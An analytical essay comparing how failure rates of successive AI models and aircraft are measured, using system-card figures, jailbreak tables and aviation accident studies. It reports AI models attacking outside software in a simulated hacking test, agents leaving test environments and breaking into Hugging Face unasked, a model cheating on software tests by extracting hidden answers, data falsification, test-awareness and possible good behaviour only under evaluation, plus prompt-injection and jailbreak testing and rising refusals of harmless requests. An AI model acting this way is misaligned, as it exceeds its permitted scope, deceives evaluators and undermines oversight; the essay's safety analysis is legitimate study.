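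Astra did worse than its predecessor in a later AISI test, a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. A pre-release version of Astra, with its filters for hacking requests switched off, attacked outside software that other people rely on in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The test was simulated, so nobody was harmed. AISI concluded that Astra carries out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

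Astra looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's decoy test and much more dangerous in AISI's. Ability may explain part of the difference. In OpenAI's tests of breaking out of closed computer environments, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. If two models are equally inclined to attack, the more skilful one will complete more attacks, so a model can be less willing to misbehave than another and still do more harm.

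The wording of the instructions also matters. OpenAI's system card describes an earlier round of the AISI test in which Astra attacked outside software in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra seems to have learned to obey stated limits better than to infer unstated ones. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the decoy test also depended on an unstated limit.

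The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

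Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, raised the concern that Astra might behave well only to pass tests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, disputes that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's simulation of programming tasks offers a partial answer. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, though a model could presumably suspect a test without mentioning it. In AISI's test, such suspicion may instead have led Astra to attack more freely, because it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated.

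Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, higher for Claude Opus 5.5 ("low") than for Opus 5 ("very low"). These ratings cover overall risk, so a more capable model can get a worse rating without misbehaving more often, because its misbehaviour could do more damage.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

OpenAI reports the largest improvement in resistance to jailbreaks. It tested each model on the same set of jailbreak attempts, most of them hard for earlier models, without the filters that protect the public service. The table shows the percentage that each model refused.

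| Subject of the request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 |
| Hacking | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 |

Part of the jump in scores with GPT-6 comes from how the test was designed. OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. Attackers have also had less time to study Astra. But half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra can't simply have memorised the answers. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation.

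Progress before GPT-6 was much less steady. GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than GPT-5.5 but refused only half as many of the high-risk biology attacks, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

OpenAI also keeps successful jailbreaks and tries them on later models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) gives this as one reason for calling Astra more robust, and the system card reports no material regressions on the old attacks. A published jailbreak therefore remains useful to the developer after it stops working for attackers. Like any list of past faults, such a collection is limited, because a new model may have weaknesses that no old attack would find.

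Two outside organisations found smaller improvements than those in OpenAI's table. Gray Swan, a security company, tested attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as web pages. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks worked 27.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% on Astra. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so the extra safety also means more refusals for legitimate researchers.

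A newer model can also be less reliable at ordinary refusals, without any jailbreak. In real conversations about hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe answer 98.3% of the time, Astra 97.0% and GPT-6 Sol 95.7%. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* notes that one of Google's newer Gemini models did worse on safety tests than its predecessors. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which in 2025 broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google attributed part of the decline to errors in the automatic grading, but the new model also followed instructions more closely, including some it should have refused.

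Comparing models over long periods is difficult because developers keep changing the tests. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests for hidden instructions because recent models nearly always pass them, and it warns against comparing scores from different system cards. Dropping old tests makes sense when developers are looking for new faults, but they may then miss an old fault that has come back.

### Failures by a model's age

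All of these comparisons are between different models. An early accident hump would appear only in a comparison of the same model at different ages, which requires counting failures by time since release.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents had left their test environments. AISI's report on its own security incident reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures come closer to an accident rate than most reports of AI incidents because they include both a count of events and a measure of exposure, but they don't account for the models' age.

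A fixed model snapshot can become safer only through changes in the filters, instructions and users around it. Those changes take effect only in real use, so repeating such tests every month would not fill the gap. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports and don't record how often people used each model. They could also show a false peak in incidents soon after launch, because journalists and hobbyists look hardest for faults in those weeks.

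These figures therefore neither show an AI hump nor rule one out. Developers could probably measure it more easily than anyone has measured the aircraft one. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using work by Astra's customers for misbehaviour. At the rate in its simulation, 100,000 tasks a week would produce about 63 serious flags, so if the rate halved during Astra's 75 days as the flagship, the drop would be clear. OpenAI would have to keep the monitor unchanged and check that customers were still giving Astra similar work.

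## New tasks for new AI models, the same flights for new aircraft

An airline that replaces its A320s with A320neos mostly flies them on the same routes, with the same crews and under the same rules. Accidents per million departures are therefore largely comparable between the two aircraft. A company that gets a new AI model may start using it for work the old one couldn't do, so the two models' failure rates may come from different kinds of work.

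The total harm a system does in a month is

total harm = Σ *nᵢ pᵢ hᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of tasks of kind *i*, *pᵢ* is the chance that one fails, and *hᵢ* is the average harm when it does. A new airliner mainly changes *p*, but a new AI model can change all three. Experience also builds up separately for each kind of task. A model can be well past its early period at drafting letters when a company first lets it pay invoices.

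### How quickly the tasks are changing

The best-known measure of the tasks AI models can do comes from METR, the research group that ran the trial of programmers using AI tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes. METR times people on software tasks, runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve of the form

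P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. METR estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. METR revised its method between the two estimates. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

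The uncertainty in the newer figure is much larger than that correction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. Even the lower bound of five hours is five times the older model's horizon.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon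 ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR considers none of these values reliable.

The difficulty remains in more recent evaluations. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

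A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. It is also a poor guide to harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic and quotes METR's acknowledgement that mistakes have serious consequences in very few of them. Mistakes do have serious consequences in many real tasks, such as changing a live database.

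The curve does show how a better model can appear worse. With *β* = 0.9, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a one-hour horizon fails on 17% of ten-minute tasks, and one with a 12-hour horizon fails on 2%. But if users switch to four-hour tasks when they get the better model, the failure rate in use rises from 17% to 27%, even though the new model is better at tasks of every length.

Developers encourage users to give AI models new kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and install software. A user can correct a badly drafted email before sending it, but a wrong entry in a customer record may take effect before anyone sees it.

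### Fewer failures and more harm

Suppose a company uses a model to draft 10,000 replies to customers each month. Its new model makes half as many mistakes, so the company also lets it issue 500 refunds.

| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, replies | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $10 | $2,000 |
| New model, replies | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $10 | $1,000 |
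| New model, refunds | 500 | 3% | 15 | $500 | $7,500 |

The failure rate per task falls from 2% to 1.1%, but the cost of failures rises from $2,000 to $8,500. The developer could truthfully say that its model had become more reliable, even though it had become more expensive for the company to use.

Whether the company is worse off depends on who issued the refunds before. If its staff did, and got 5% of them wrong, their mistakes cost $12,500 a month, and the total has fallen from $14,500 to $8,500. The company would break even if staff had got 2.6% wrong. If nobody issued such refunds before, the whole $7,500 is new, and the company has to weigh it against the value of the refunds.

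The timing of new tasks can also hide an early hump in losses or create a false one. A cautious company might use a new model only for replies at first and add refunds three months later. The company's losses would then rise as the model got older, even if the model was improving at both jobs.

### New cockpit displays and different trips

Makers of light aircraft replaced round dials with computer screens, an arrangement pilots call a glass cockpit. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined light aircraft had glass cockpits. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested whether the screens had made flying safer, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports no significant overall improvement.

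The study covered 8,364 single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006, of which 5,516 had screens and the rest had dials, according to AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010). By the end of 2008, the aircraft with screens had been in 125 accidents and those with dials in 141, though there were about half as many aircraft with dials. But in 2006 and 2007, the aircraft with screens had 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.43 for those with dials, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. These rates are based on small numbers of accidents.

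The NTSB found that people used the two groups of aircraft differently. Flying schools favoured the aircraft with dials. These made many short flights, and a larger share of their accidents happened during take-off and landing, at speeds people usually survive. The aircraft with screens made longer trips and spent more time in cloud and poor visibility, where accidents are more often fatal. On instructional flights, both groups had equally low fatal accident rates.

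The aircraft with dials flew more hours each, so some of their extra accidents reflected more flying. AeroSafety World describes the two groups' total accident rates per flight hour as roughly the same for 2006 and 2007 combined.

Different trips may not be the whole explanation. The pilots who had accidents in aircraft with screens were more experienced and better qualified on average, but the records did not show how much of that experience was with screens. The screens could also fail in unfamiliar ways. In a 2007 accident in New Mexico, a blocked air-pressure tube left the pilot without airspeed, altitude or rate of climb, and the display did not indicate why. On an old panel, the blockage would have disabled only the airspeed indicator.

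A larger study from 2012 points more strongly to the aircraft and their use. Kenny's *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft* followed more than 20,000 aircraft for the safety institute of AOPA, a US pilots' association. Screens had arrived at almost the same time as fast new designs such as the Cirrus SR22, so a simple comparison, AOPA explains, puts most of the slower training aircraft in the group with dials and nearly all the SR22s in the group with screens. Kenny instead compared screens with dials within three groups of similar aircraft. The overall differences almost disappeared, although aircraft with screens had more accidents during take-offs and landings in every group.

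The kind of aircraft mattered much more. Among established designs with dials, the low-powered Cessnas and Pipers had 8.7 accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years, and the faster models had 3.7. But about 10% of accidents in the slower aircraft were fatal, compared with 32% in the faster ones, so the slower group had roughly 0.9 fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years and the faster group had 1.2. An owner who moved from the slower group to the faster one would have been less likely to have an accident but slightly more likely to have a fatal one, much like the company that added refunds.

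Kenny had to count years in service because the FAA does not publish flight hours for each model, but a training aircraft may fly far more hours in a year than a private one. AOPA has also withdrawn the study. An editor's note on AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety* gives no reason for the withdrawal and no date for republication. However, the NTSB's data on how people used the aircraft support the same general point.

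### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Aviation regulators have also allowed a new use of aircraft gradually, as evidence accumulated. For many years, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985, the FAA began to approve longer distances under a programme called ETOPS (FAA, 2003). The limit rose to 120 minutes and then, from 1988, to 180. In some circumstances, airlines could get approval to exceed these limits by 15%, to 138 or 207 minutes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) put the programme into regulation and extended it beyond 180 minutes.

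For each step, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged across the world fleet over 12 months. The last column shows why the rate has to fall. If each engine shuts down *λ* times an hour, the flight lasts *T* hours and the diversion takes *D* hours, the chance of losing one engine and then the other is about 2*λT* × *λD*. The calculation assumes eight-hour flights and, in the last row, a five-hour diversion.

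| Permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Double failures per billion flights |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 80 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 19 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 8 |

The permitted distance grew, but the calculated risk per flight fell because the chance of both engines failing depends on the square of the shutdown rate. For 120-minute approval, the manufacturer must also show how it would reduce a shutdown rate above 0.02 to that level.

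The formula assumes that the engines fail independently, which isn't always true. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic, and both engines stopped. The pilots glided the plane to the Azores, and everyone survived.

A manufacturer normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service with the same combination of aircraft and engine. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it would see about five shutdowns in that time, enough for a rough estimate. The FAA can count experience with another aircraft toward those hours, but a significant portion must come from the new one.

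Another route lets a manufacturer gain approval before an aircraft has any service record. Boeing used an early version of it for the 777. The manufacturer must identify relevant problems on its earlier airliners and show what it has done to prevent each one on the new aircraft. It must also test the engine installation, fly long diversions on one engine and track every fault until it is solved. A middle route requires at least 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the same tests. A rule the FAA (2007) adopted at the same time requires the fleet's engine shutdown rate to stay low after approval.

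For an AI model, the equivalent of distance from an airport is how much it can do before someone can stop it and undo its work. A company could have a new model prepare refunds for approval, then let it issue small ones itself, and allow larger ones only after it has a good record. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds go wrong, the company would need about 3,000 refunds without an error. At 100 a day, that takes a month, nearly half the typical interval between OpenAI's flagship models.

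Limits on use are also harder to enforce with AI agents. A twin-engine airliner doesn't cross an ocean unless an airline sends it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone giving them that task.

### Uses that change little

Most everyday AI use is much closer to a new aircraft flying the same routes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming only 4.2%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied.

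OpenAI introduced several models during that period, but people kept using them for these tasks. Researchers can compare how often different models fail at editing emails, much as they can compare accident rates across airliners on the same route. The evidence on negative flips and old habits also applies most directly to these tasks, because users already have a working routine that a new model can disrupt.

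The balance between these uses still shifted. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, and looking up information rose from 14% to 24%, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. People can judge an edited email by reading it, but they may not notice a false answer to a factual question. Daily messages also rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion in a year. Even if the failure rate per message had halved, the number of failures would have almost tripled.

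The study also covers only personal accounts, so it omits business subscriptions and software that calls OpenAI's models directly, where tasks are probably changing fastest. It ends more than a year before Astra. Other companies' users may also do different work. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% of work-related conversations with Claude concerned programming. Their study classifies messages by subject rather than by what is at stake, so a request for a running plan and a question about chest pain could both count as practical guidance.

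Even at AI companies, tasks may be changing more slowly than METR's time horizons suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work there is messier than benchmark tasks and that models can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and has little comparable data from Anthropic. But if the argument also holds for other workplaces, more of the work given to a new model will resemble what its predecessor did.

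Developers could check this by grouping requests as Kenny grouped aircraft, by the kind of task and by whether the model only gives advice or also acts on it. For tasks that both the old and new models do, they could compare failure rates and look for an early hump. For new tasks, the old model has no failure rate to compare, so the best comparison may be with the people who used to do the work.
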